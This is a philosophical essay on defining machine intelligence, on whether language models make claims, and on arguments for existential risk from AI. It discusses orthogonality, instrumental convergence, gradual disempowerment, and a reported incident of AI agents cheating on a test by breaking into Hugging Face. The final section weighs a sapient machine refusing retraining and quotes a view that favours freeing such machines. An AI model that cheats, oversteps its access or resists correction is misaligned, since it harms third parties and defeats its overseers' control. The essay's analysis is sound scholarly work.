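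Suppose each of the 118 video games takes at least 100 bits to describe. Their combined weight is then at most 118 × 2^(−100), or about 10^(−28). Winning every game would show only that a model's Υ is at least some number below 10^(−28), and losing every game would rule out almost no values of Υ. However, if the reference machine had all 118 games built in, seven bits could identify each one, so the games could make up a large part of the sum.

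Random sampling works much better. If someone draws 10,000 environments in proportion to their weights, the average reward has a standard error of at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Legg and Veness's test is based on this idea. Benchmark designers choose games and puzzles because people find them interesting or useful, so their results don't have the same error bound. Estimating Υ from those results requires assuming that success in the chosen tasks correlates with success in the rest. The correlation between the sequence test and Epoch's index supports a modest version of that assumption, but neither includes the tiny interactive programs that contribute most to the sum.

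### Does a model that gives reasons make claims?

No score of this kind settles whether a model is sapient. *AGI imagined* places definitions of general intelligence on a spectrum, with compression tests such as SuperARC at one end and Chollet's definition in the middle. Its own view, at the other end, is that intelligence includes taking part in a normative order.

Brandom's parrot failed because it could only say "That's red", whereas language models can do much more with their sentences. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton gives the example of a model answering that Paris is the capital of France. The answer supports "Paris is in France" and excludes "Lyon is the capital", and the model adjusts what it says when someone corrects it. In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) argues that any AI system able to play Brandom's game, by offering reasons and asking others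 for theirs, can have a place in the space of reasons. He adds that the extreme complexity of neural networks does not rule this out.

Inferentialism may also help explain how the models work. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that it suits language models because it explains meaning by relations among expressions rather than starting from a link between words and things. It also lets them leave open whether a model has intentions, since Brandom starts from the norms of language rather than the contents of minds. They acknowledge a tension because a network computes with numbers below the level of words, while inferentialism is about claims.

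They also propose that truth for language models is a matter of consensus, based partly on training from human feedback. In this training, people rank several answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. A two-point difference in its scores corresponds to a predicted 88 per cent chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers, while limiting how far it departs from its earlier behaviour. But agreement is a weak standard of truth. The judges who rewarded the answer "no lead" agreed with one another even though the water contained lead.

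Kublikowski (2025), in *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?*, also sees a resemblance between the models and Brandom's theory. He compares the way a model relates words to their context with Brandom's explanation of how "it" can refer back to a museum named in the previous sentence. But he denies that current systems understand language, and says the basic difference between them and people is that people are conscious of their own reasoning. This goes further than Brandom, who leaves open whether sapience requires sentience.

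Sambrotta's (2026) *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”* offers a more thoroughly inferentialist denial, defending and extending the article named in its title. According to Sambrotta, the article argues that models conform to patterns of inference without following rules. Without this distinction, nobody could be regularly wrong, because someone who always calls whales fish would be following her own rule perfectly.

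Sambrotta thinks training from feedback doesn't close the gap. When adults correct a child, they treat her as committed to what she said and expect her to answer for it, whereas training only changes which words a model is likely to produce. This fairly describes feedback from someone who ranks answers and never asks the model to defend them. It is less convincing when a user writes, "You said Lyon a minute ago, so which is it?" Correcting a child also changes her brain, so the physical process of learning can't be what makes the difference.

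Sambrotta considers three other ways to classify what chatbots produce:

- A model might assert things on someone else's behalf, like a press officer. He rejects this because there is usually no identifiable person or body it speaks for.
- It might be partway to asserting things, like a toddler. He rejects this too, because he thinks models respond to statistics about words and not, even partly, to norms of inference.
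- Users might be engaged in make-believe, treating the output as if a responsible speaker had produced it. He favours this view and calls the results "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but commit nobody.

Make-believe is an odd description of what many users do, because people plan journeys around a chatbot's answers, whereas a theatre audience stays seated when an actor shouts "Fire!" Sambrotta could reply that travellers also rely on maps without thinking that a map asserts anything. But unlike a map, a chatbot will produce a justification when asked.

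Leighton takes a middle position by separating responsiveness to norms from ownership of them. A model is responsive if it tracks what follows from its answers and corrects them when challenged. It would own its claims if it treated them as commitments for which others could hold it accountable. Leighton thinks current models are already responsive but lack the capacities for ownership.

### Responsibility and testimony

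In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) explain why machines might be unable to take ownership of what they say. Following Brandom, they hold that asserting something is an action for which the speaker is responsible. Most writers on the ethics of AI think machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. If both claims are right, machines can't assert anything, and their output isn't testimony.

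A machine's output can still be evidence. Someone who knows that a parrot is reliable can infer from its squawk that something red is nearby. For Sparrow and Flenady, the output becomes a usable claim when a qualified person vouches for it. If a hospital relies on a program that reads scans and the program misses a tumour, the person who vouched for the result can't meet her responsibility by pointing to the program's output. But she may not be able to check how the program reached its result, so holding her responsible can be unfair. They conclude that society can cover this gap in responsibility with agreed practices but never close it.

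Sparrow and Flenady recognise that ChatGPT can sometimes report that red things are coloured and not green. They answer that understanding "red" also involves action, and that ChatGPT can't stop at a red light. Brandom makes a similar point about a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grab her favourite toy and run. This part of Sparrow and Flenady's argument is fragile, since a driverless car can stop at a red light and engineers could connect a language model to one. They would still say that nobody could hold the car responsible if it failed to stop.

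They argue that responsibility makes sense only for beings that could feel remorse and suffer punishment. We recognise these feelings in faces, voices and bodies, and a machine has no face, voice or body that would let us tell real remorse from pretence. They admit this is controversial but say the larger argument depends only on the conclusion that machines aren't responsible.

Corporations are an awkward case for Sparrow and Flenady. The heater company has no face, yet customers hold it to its promises and courts can fine it. They could point to the directors, who can feel remorse. That would make the company's responsibility depend on people inside it, which a language model doesn't have.

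### What would count as evidence?

An experimenter could test how well a model keeps track of its commitments. Suppose she leads it to say that a metal bar is copper, and it infers that the bar melts at about 1,085 °C and conducts electricity. She also gives it a meter reading that shows the bar conducting. Then she gives it good evidence that the bar is aluminium. The model should withdraw its claims about copper and the melting point, but keep the claim that the bar conducts, because the meter reading independently supports it. In another trial, she should challenge a claim with a bad reason to see whether the model stands by it or agrees with whoever spoke last.

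The two sides would read a good result differently.

| Source | What a good result would show | What the model would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Marchettoni | That it can play the game | Nothing, if it can really play |
| Leighton | That it responds to norms | Ownership of its commitments |
| Sambrotta | That it conforms to patterns of inference | The standing to make commitments |
| Sparrow and Flenady | That someone might reasonably vouch for it | Moral responsibility |

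Sambrotta accepts that chatbots offer reasons and retract claims when prompted, but calls this a simulation of assertion. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, explains why more of this behaviour wouldn't be enough. In his view, a system can make a commitment only if it occupies a place in a practice where others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements. He calls this criterion "positional" and holds that no behaviour can show that a system meets it.

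Fenoglio applies this to experiments on whether models can report on themselves. Some models given extra training in a particular tendency could describe that tendency when asked. When Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's processing, the model's reports about itself sometimes changed, though very unreliably. Fenoglio accepts these results but says they concern only causes and effects, much as a fuel gauge reports on the state of its car without being expected to give reasons.

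A criterion can be reasonable even if no performance can meet it. A person becomes a judge only when someone appoints her, however well she knows the law, but those who appoint judges do consider how well the candidates know it. Similarly, the experiment with the metal bar couldn't give a model the standing of a speaker, but its result could give people a reason to grant or refuse that standing.

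Sanctions are harder to arrange. Sparrow and Flenady connect punishment with suffering, and nobody knows how to tell whether a machine suffers. Brandom's story of the hut suggests that a sanction need not involve suffering and can change only what someone is allowed to do. For example, a software team might let a model change the team's code without review, then withdraw this permission after a series of mistakes.

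Taking away a model's permission doesn't by itself sanction the model, just as disconnecting a faulty smoke alarm doesn't sanction the alarm. The model would also have to be able to contest the decision, and the team would have to consider itself obliged to answer the model's objections. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. At present, when a model gets something wrong, people generally hold a developer, an employer or a user responsible. On Brandom's account, standing depends on how people treat one another, so current models lack a speaker's full standing even if they could pass every test of reasoning.

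## Does denying that optimizers are intelligent answer the argument for AI risk?

A language model can write working code or a persuasive email whether or not it has a speaker's standing. Someone who reserves the word "intelligent" for sapient beings might still try to dismiss warnings about *superintelligence*, a system that far outperforms people in virtually every field. If no optimizer is intelligent, none is superintelligent, and the warnings seem not to apply to any optimizer. Whether this argument succeeds depends on what the warnings mean by intelligence.

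### Bostrom's argument

The best-known argument comes from Bostrom and has three premises:

1. More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.
2. Whatever its final goal, a sufficiently intelligent agent will probably have reasons to keep itself running, protect its goal from change and acquire resources.
3. People may build a system so intelligent that they can't control it.

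Such a system might therefore pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival, and nobody could stop it. This makes it an *existential risk*, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the first premise the *orthogonality thesis* and the second the *instrumental convergence thesis*. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom thinks it could be as odd as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. An instrumental goal is a means to something else. Suppose a machine's only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, but people might stop it by switching it off or changing its goal. They also occupy land and use energy that could run computers. Even a machine with the goal of making just 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking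 that it had made them properly, as long as checking didn't set back its other goals.

By intelligence, Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He deliberately leaves out richer ideas of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning. He warns that questions about rationality and morality shouldn't distract us from systems that fail such standards but are still very powerful.

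### Replacing the word

Bostrom's definition already describes an optimizer, so the argument changes little when the word "intelligence" disappears.

| Premise | Version about optimizers | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | An optimizer of more or less any power could push outcomes up more or less any ordering | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence | Powerful optimizers will tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources | Only for optimizers that plan and can act in many domains |
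| Loss of control | People may build an optimizer too powerful for them to control | Yes |

Orthogonality is easier to accept in this form, because Yudkowsky's measure already separates the ordering from the power. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) similarly restates the thesis as the claim that optimizers of any achievable power could exist for any state of the world.

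Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, makes a similar substitution. He thinks "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence", which he keeps only because everyone uses it. He also narrows the thesis by excluding goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid, and goals so complex that the agent could hardly keep track of them. Anyone who denies this narrower thesis must say that there is some goal no efficient algorithm could ever pursue. It would follow that no system of rewards could train such an algorithm, and that a rich society with a million years to work on it could not design one. Armstrong adds that a society strongly motivated to achieve the goal would also have to fail, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

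His last point proves less than the others. If somebody offered a country a fortune to count the sand on Boracay, its people would presumably do it, but for the money. The example shows that a capable group can work towards a strange goal, not that it can have one for its own sake. That difference may not matter much to people affected by the work, such as those who live on the beach.

Instrumental convergence is the premise that needs revising, because it doesn't hold for every optimizer. A program that plays perfect checkers is a powerful optimizer in its domain, but it will never try to buy a faster computer, because all it can do is move pieces. Natural selection has produced animals that protect themselves, but it doesn't plan its own survival. The premise therefore has to be limited to optimizers that plan ahead, act in many domains and include themselves in their model of the world.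 None of these conditions requires an optimizer to give reasons or answer for its claims.

The premise is open to doubt even for such optimizers. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish the strong version that the argument for existential risk requires. An agent can have some reason to acquire resources without trying to take everything. A delivery firm would benefit from more vans, but it doesn't try to seize the country's roads, because the attempt would cost too much and probably fail. Bostrom himself notes that an agent may have little to gain from expansion if it lacks cheap technology or faces rivals of similar power. This objection is serious, but it applies equally whether the system is called an "intelligent agent" or an "optimizer".

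The premises also don't establish how likely a disaster is. Bostrom points out that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be difficult in practice. Armstrong treats the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

Others state the argument without either word. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses a version in which AI systems keep improving until they become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity. This version is harder to defend than Bostrom's because it predicts destruction rather than a risk of it. But denying that optimizers are intelligent does not answer it, since it does not depend on what "intelligence" means.

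### Müller and Cannon's objection

A critic can also object that the argument relies on two different abilities but calls both "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the *singularity claim* that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each.

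The singularity claim is about *general intelligence*, the kind people have, but more of it, while the orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given goal. An argument that switches meanings in this way is invalid. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't fix the problem, because orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part, and the rest of general intelligence might still affect an agent's goals.

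Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and the general of his army. The soldier has orders and looks for good ways to carry them out. He has to think about many things, including how to stay alive, but his problem stays the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is. As the battle changes, she decides which positions matter, and she may accept defeat in one place to win the war. Müller and Cannon call this moving between *frames*, which determine what is relevant to a problem. An adult playing chess with a small child also moves between frames if she lets the child win because she decides that the child's enjoyment matters more than winning.

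They then try to make the argument valid by giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If it means general intelligence, they think orthogonality becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, including on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder why she was doing it, and a system that greatly exceeds human abilities should be able to wonder too.

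If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the singularity claim instead. AlphaGo and AlphaZero already play board games better than any human, and neither threatens humanity. A chess program has no information about the world beyond its 64 squares. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could play better with more computing power, that it needs electricity, and that people might turn it off. But a program that could think about these things seems to have general intelligence. They ask why it would not then think about its own goals too.

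As an example, they imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program, and list thoughts that it seems able or unable to have under the standard argument. The table shows some of these thoughts.

| Thoughts the argument needs the program to have | Thoughts the argument seems to exclude |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and pay my opponent to lose | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
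| I can't win if someone turns me off | Some things are more important than my winning at Go |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal |

Müller and Cannon see no good reason to place the boundary there. They allow that a continuum may run from strictly instrumental intelligence to unlimited reflection on goals, and that some technical design might fall in between.

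Müller and Cannon also consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to add that no goal is better than any other, so that reflecting on goals is impossible and people who think they do it are mistaken. This would save orthogonality, but those who warn about AI would have to state and defend this relativism, and admit that human extinction is bad only by their own standards. According to Müller and Cannon, they have neither stated nor defended it.

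The other repair is to suppose that a machine could see what it ought to do but lack any motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon ask whether moral insight without motivation is possible, whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, and whether one that did would be dangerous. They add that this repair makes orthogonality unnecessary, because the machine's lack of moral motivation would replace it in the argument.

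They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, though they allow that they may have missed one. They still accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly.

### Wider means and fixed ends

The list of thoughts combines a wider frame with a new way of comparing plans, but these changes can happen separately. Suppose a Go program compares plans only by their estimated chance of winning. At first it considers only moves on the board, and its best plan has a 60 per cent chance. Its designers then let it send emails and transfer money, and it finds that bribing the opponent would raise the chance to 90 per cent. It now works in a much wider frame, but it still compares plans in the same way. The thought that bribery is dishonourable would affect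 its choice only if dishonour changed the chance of winning.

This gives a reason for drawing a line, though not exactly where Müller and Cannon draw it. The first column of their list contains predictions about what would help the program win. The second also contains a prediction, that world domination may cause suffering. A program that deals with people would need to know this, since suffering people are likely to resist. It would also need to understand honour well enough to predict which opponents would refuse a bribe. Such a program could model every step of somebody's ethical reflection and use the result only to choose its next move.

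Müller and Cannon's example of a general doesn't show that the line is arbitrary either. She changes her mind about which battle to fight, but she does it to win the war, and that goal stays fixed. If she asked whether the war was just, she would be judging her end as well as her means, but a general can be brilliant without ever asking that.

AIXI combines the widest possible frame, which covers every computable environment, with the fixed goal of maximizing reward. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that AIXI cannot revise its reward function. AIXI therefore shows that the combination they doubt is at least coherent. But because it needs unlimited computation, it doesn't show that engineers could build such a system.

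### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström answered Müller and Cannon within months. Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the case for AI risk needs only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental until someone finds a clear counterexample.

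Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, able but not inclined to, unwilling to revise them after reflecting, or unable to act on the revision. Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence can do whatever people can, and the last because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, and thinks this may depend on its design.

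Häggström's main argument is that reflection would rarely lead a machine to revise its goal. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and switching would mean fewer of them, so it keeps its goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy all paperclips unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and offer to maintain 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first machine would then change its goal, but only because doing so served the old one.

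Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which a thought might be accessible to a machine. It is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to conclude that it is. Häggström says the same about the thought "Killing all humans has negative utility". For a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, so it would correctly judge the sentence false.

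This part of the reply isn't convincing. When people call killing bad, they don't mean that it leads to fewer wins at Go, so a machine that reads the sentence that way is evaluating a different claim. An inferentialist would add that a speaker's private goals don't determine what her words commit her to. Häggström does better when he fixes the claim's meaning as "killing all humans would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering." The machine could accept this and carry on, because it doesn't care about that total.

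The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a superintelligence couldn't recognise a worthier goal than making paperclips and adopt it. Häggström replied that the goal of a machine that did so would never have been simply to make paperclips, but to make them until it found something better. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he was trying to defend.

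### Knowing what is right and caring about it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends orthogonality by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. Orthogonality is about the relation between intelligence and goals, so it is compatible with intelligence bringing skill in moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and give the right answer whenever asked what it ought to do. Dung accepts Müller and Cannon's point that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goals, but denies that it would need to have any motive for changing them.

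People sometimes change their goals, so Dung has to explain why machines might not. He suggests that a person's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This is doubtful, since hunger strikers give up food for a reason. Dung could answer that they are acting on a goal that matters more to them, but then it becomes hard to say which human goals are final.

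Dung's other answer relies on how developers train current systems. The same reinforcement learning methods can train a system to maximise many different rewards, including pointless ones. Some agents trained on video games learned to move in circles endlessly because this earned points. They became more skilled without starting to question whether the points were worth collecting. Dung acknowledges that solving a wide range of complex real-world problems might require particular kinds of reward, and that systems trained by other methods might not have final goals in the same sense.

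Someone could still argue that moral knowledge necessarily motivates whoever has it. This would protect people only if there are objective moral facts, a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn them, and learning them would make it act accordingly. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his reply. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral facts. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards *moral internalism*, the view that sincere moral judgements motivate the people who make them.

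Dung replies that internalism doesn't predict what a machine will do. An internalist can accept that a professor might write excellent books on ethics without ever feeling any inclination to act morally. She would say that the professor isn't making sincere moral judgements, however well he uses the words. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, she could correctly say the same about it, but the machine would be no less dangerous.

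The same applies to sapience. An inferentialist might deny that the paperclip machine really makes claims, on the grounds that only a being moved by reasons can. But he has drawn this conclusion from the machine's behaviour, and he hasn't given anyone a reason to expect it to behave differently.

Häggström concludes that since the Tall Order might be false, the risk is greater than zero. That conclusion is weak by itself, because almost any imaginable disaster has a probability above zero. Häggström himself puts the risk at around 10 per cent over the next hundred years, but he bases that estimate on a book-length argument made elsewhere.

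### Could a system without sapience be dangerous?

These replies show that great capability and fixed goals are compatible in principle. A defender of Müller and Cannon can still make the empirical claim that no system without sapience will ever become capable enough to be dangerous.

This claim has to be about abilities. On Brandom's account, sapience also involves a standing that others grant, but a machine's effects don't depend on that standing. If everyone stopped treating a program's output as claims, the program could still transfer money from any account it had access to. A lack of sapience could limit a system's power only if the system lacked some skill that dangerous plans require, such as working out what follows from new information.

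The claim has some support. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other, so that a machine could not easily have one ability without the other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios based on orthogonality highly unrealistic, because knowledge and values evolved together in living things and both serve survival and growth. But values that serve an organism's own survival don't have to suit anyone else. A tiger's intelligence involves such values, but tigers are still dangerous to people.

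Some critics of orthogonality acknowledge that the risk remains. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that competition favours agents whose goals lead them to increase their own intelligence and keep their options open. It concludes that agents may drift towards improving intelligence for its own sake, with no guarantee that this will be compatible with human beings. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, holds that only self-maintaining systems such as organisms have goals of their own, so an ordinary program would never try to preserve itself unless someone told it to. Yet he grants that Deep Blue could cause a catastrophe if people gave it unlimited resources and ordered it to improve its chess by taking over the internet. He would blame the people, which seems right, but blaming them wouldn't reduce the damage.

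Natural selection is the clearest case of dangerous power without sapience. It makes no claims and understands nothing, but it has produced plagues that killed large parts of populations. It also produces antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which doctors still struggle to treat even though they understand how resistance arises. These examples refute the claim if "dangerous" means able to kill millions of people. They don't show that a system without sapience could outwit people trying to stop it, since natural selection has no plans and people can often get ahead of it with vaccines and new drugs.

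Markets are a less clear case. A fishing fleet can destroy the fish stock it depends on even when every captain sees it happening, because a captain who stays in port leaves the fish to the others. The market works through people who make claims, although it makes none itself. Someone who thinks dangerous capability requires sapience can therefore accept this example, because the captains are sapient.

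AI agents provide more direct evidence, because no person chooses each of their steps. In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, according to an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems (summarised in Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR had already documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

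The agents looked beyond the task in front of them for other ways to succeed, which Müller and Cannon thought an instrumental system would struggle to do. Either a system can do this without sapience, or the agents were sapient and that did not keep them within the test. One agent refused to join in because it judged another's activity malicious, according to a passage that a reader quotes in a LessWrong discussion of the investigation. At least one of these agents could therefore make that judgement, but others went ahead.

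The incident is weaker evidence for Bostrom's second premise. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to do so. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took an egregious action to gain long-term power. Breaking into a company to do better on a test is much less extreme than trying to take control of the world, and we can't tell from the known incidents whether more capable systems would try to do that.

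If the empirical claim is true, any machine capable enough to be dangerous would be sapient. This would be reassuring only if nobody could build such a machine, or if its sapience would lead it to choose goals that people could live with.

### Losing control without a takeover

Bostrom's argument is about an agent that overpowers people in pursuit of its own goal. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes of this kind with *accumulative* ones, which build up from smaller disruptions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make an argument of the second kind, in which no machine needs to seek power and no sudden jump in capability occurs.

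Economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that these systems can't run without human work and thought. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Someone who wants a coffee can get one because she earns money, and because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by helping to provide it.

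Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do. If AI systems can do both kinds of task more cheaply than people, firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that don't. Workers will then earn a smaller share of income and have less influence as consumers, and strikes will achieve little. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies will have less reason to care what its citizens want.

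These changes can reinforce one another. Voters might want laws that protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because people as a whole could lose their influence even if every system obeyed its owner perfectly.

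The process could be hard to notice while people were getting richer. Suppose households spend 100 units a year in an economy of 200. Decades later they spend 150 in an economy of 3,000. They can buy 50% more, but their share of spending has fallen from half to a twentieth, so their wishes have much less effect on what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

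This argument uses neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence, and it doesn't require anything to be superintelligent, so Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation doesn't apply to it. It doesn't require a sapient machine either. An employer who replaces an accountant with a program cares whether the accounts are correct and what the program costs, not whether the program has committed itself to what the accounts say. An inferentialist could object that some jobs, such as negotiating a treaty, require a being that can make promises. But a government could have a program draft and negotiate the treaty, and the only human role might be for a minister to sign it.

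The argument has weaknesses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues may also underestimate influence that doesn't depend on work, such as the considerable political power of retired people in many democracies. That example is only partly reassuring, because the governments that pay retirees' pensions still depend on millions of workers.

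Denying that optimizers are sapient makes this scenario more troubling. A loan applicant can ask a bank clerk why she turned him down, and she has to reconsider if her reasons are bad. If the program that replaces her only simulates giving reasons, the applicant has to find a person who will answer for the decision. That becomes harder as the bank employs fewer people who understand how the program decides.

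## Would a system that revises its goals by reasoning be safe?

A machine that met the normative definition of intelligence could reconsider a decision when the reasons for it turn out to be bad, which is what a bank customer needs after losing a loan to a bad decision. Negarestani and Moynihan conclude that people have less to fear from such a machine than from an optimizer with a fixed goal.

### The hopeful argument

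Negarestani holds that a machine with the full range of human conceptual abilities could have "neither indelible norms nor fixed goals", even if its makers had wired it to maximise paperclips. Moynihan quotes this and infers that fears of a superintelligence with vast abilities and trivial values are probably overwrought. *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019) likewise reports Negarestani's book as concluding that nobody need fear a malevolent AGI, because it could update its goals in discussion with people or other machines.

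The argument applies Negarestani's rule that no goal is exempt from rational challenge, so a machine that responds to reasons must be open to questioning why it should make paperclips at all. On this view, the idea of a sapient paperclip maximizer is incoherent, because anything sapient could question its goal.

The second part of Negarestani's e-flux essay "What Is Philosophy?" also distinguishes ends that an action can complete from ends that it can't. Putting a piece of rotten food in the bin completes the end of avoiding it, but staying healthy is never finished and keeps guiding what a person does. He thinks the highest form of intelligence would act from ends of the second kind, such as health and freedom. Making paperclips could also go on forever, so endlessness can't be the whole difference. It matters more that people can keep learning what health consists in and change their behaviour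 accordingly, while there is little to learn about what a count of paperclips is for.

The argument that such a system would be safe needs two assumptions. The first is that reasons can determine which goals to pursue as well as how to achieve them. Otherwise, a machine could know everything about how to make paperclips and still have no reason to consider why it should make them. The second is that recognising a reason motivates the system to act on it. Without that motivation, a machine might agree that it ought to stop making paperclips but continue anyway.

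### Kant and Hume on reasons

Kant defends the first assumption in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He imagines someone who borrows money by promising to repay it, although she knows she can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and she couldn't borrow money this way. She therefore can't consistently want everyone to follow her policy. This rules out her plan whatever she wants the money for.

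Kant also argues that rational beings are ends in themselves. On one common reading, a person who thinks her goals are worth pursuing because she chose them must value the capacity to choose goals. Other people have the same capacity, so she can't consistently treat them merely as means to her own goals. If this argument works, it also gives a machine that chooses its own goals a reason not to turn people into paperclips.

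Kant argues for the assumption about motivation with an example in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). A prince orders a man to give false evidence against an innocent person and threatens to hang him if he refuses. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but Kant thinks he would admit that he could, because he knows that he should. Kant infers that recognising a duty can move someone to act even against his love of life.

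David Hume had denied both assumptions in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In his view, reasoning shows people what is true and what causes what, but it leads them to act only if they already want something. A forecast of rain gives a walker a reason to take an umbrella only if she would rather stay dry. Hume accepts the consequence that preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger isn't contrary to reason. In a later work, he describes a man who exercises for his health and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. If someone asks why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give.

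A follower of Hume can explain Kant's examples in terms of desires. The man facing the gallows might refuse because he pities the innocent person or can't bear to be a liar. The borrower will worry about her policy only if she cares whether everyone could act as she does. A machine that lacked these desires could understand Kant's arguments perfectly without changing its behavior.

Kantians have a good answer to part of this. Someone may want to be healthy and know that she needs to exercise, but still stay on the sofa. People call her irrational because she isn't doing what her own goal requires. To act rationally, she has to respond to a norm about taking the means to her ends, so it isn't absurd to suppose that a reasoner could respond to norms about the ends themselves. But this shows only that such motivation is possible. Kant himself thought people often recognise a duty and fail to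 act on it, and that only a perfectly rational being would always do as it should.

Even if Kant is right, safety follows only if the system can revise its goals, if it actually does so, and if the revisions favour humans.

### Able to revise, but willing?

The normative definition requires a system to be able to revise its goals. Developers would still have to find out whether their machine meets the definition, and its conversation might mislead them, because a machine could produce excellent objections to its goal and still pursue the goal.

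It is harder to predict whether a system that can revise its goals will do so. A system has a motive to protect its present goals, which is part of the argument for AI risk. In 2008, Steve Omohundro counted this motive among the basic drives of advanced AI. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse the pill because he doesn't want people killed and knows he would kill them after taking it.

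An inferentialist can reply that this applies only to systems whose present goal is their only standard, whereas a sapient being also cares whether its reasons are good and whether its commitments conflict. That is a fair reply about goals changed by argument, but Gandhi's pill would change his goals without argument. He could be willing to discuss nonviolence with anyone and still refuse to take a drug that would change his mind about it.

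The same distinction would matter to developers who wanted to correct a sapient machine. Retraining would change its goals without giving it a reason to change them, so it could refuse on the same grounds as Gandhi. Its refusal might protect people if the developers were malicious, but it would also refuse if its goal was harmful and the developers had failed to persuade it. It could then be harder to correct than a machine that has no opinion about being retrained. Negarestani's principle in the e-flux essay favours the sapient machine. He tells its makers to "liberate that which liberates itself from you", and regards anything else as a continuation of slavery.

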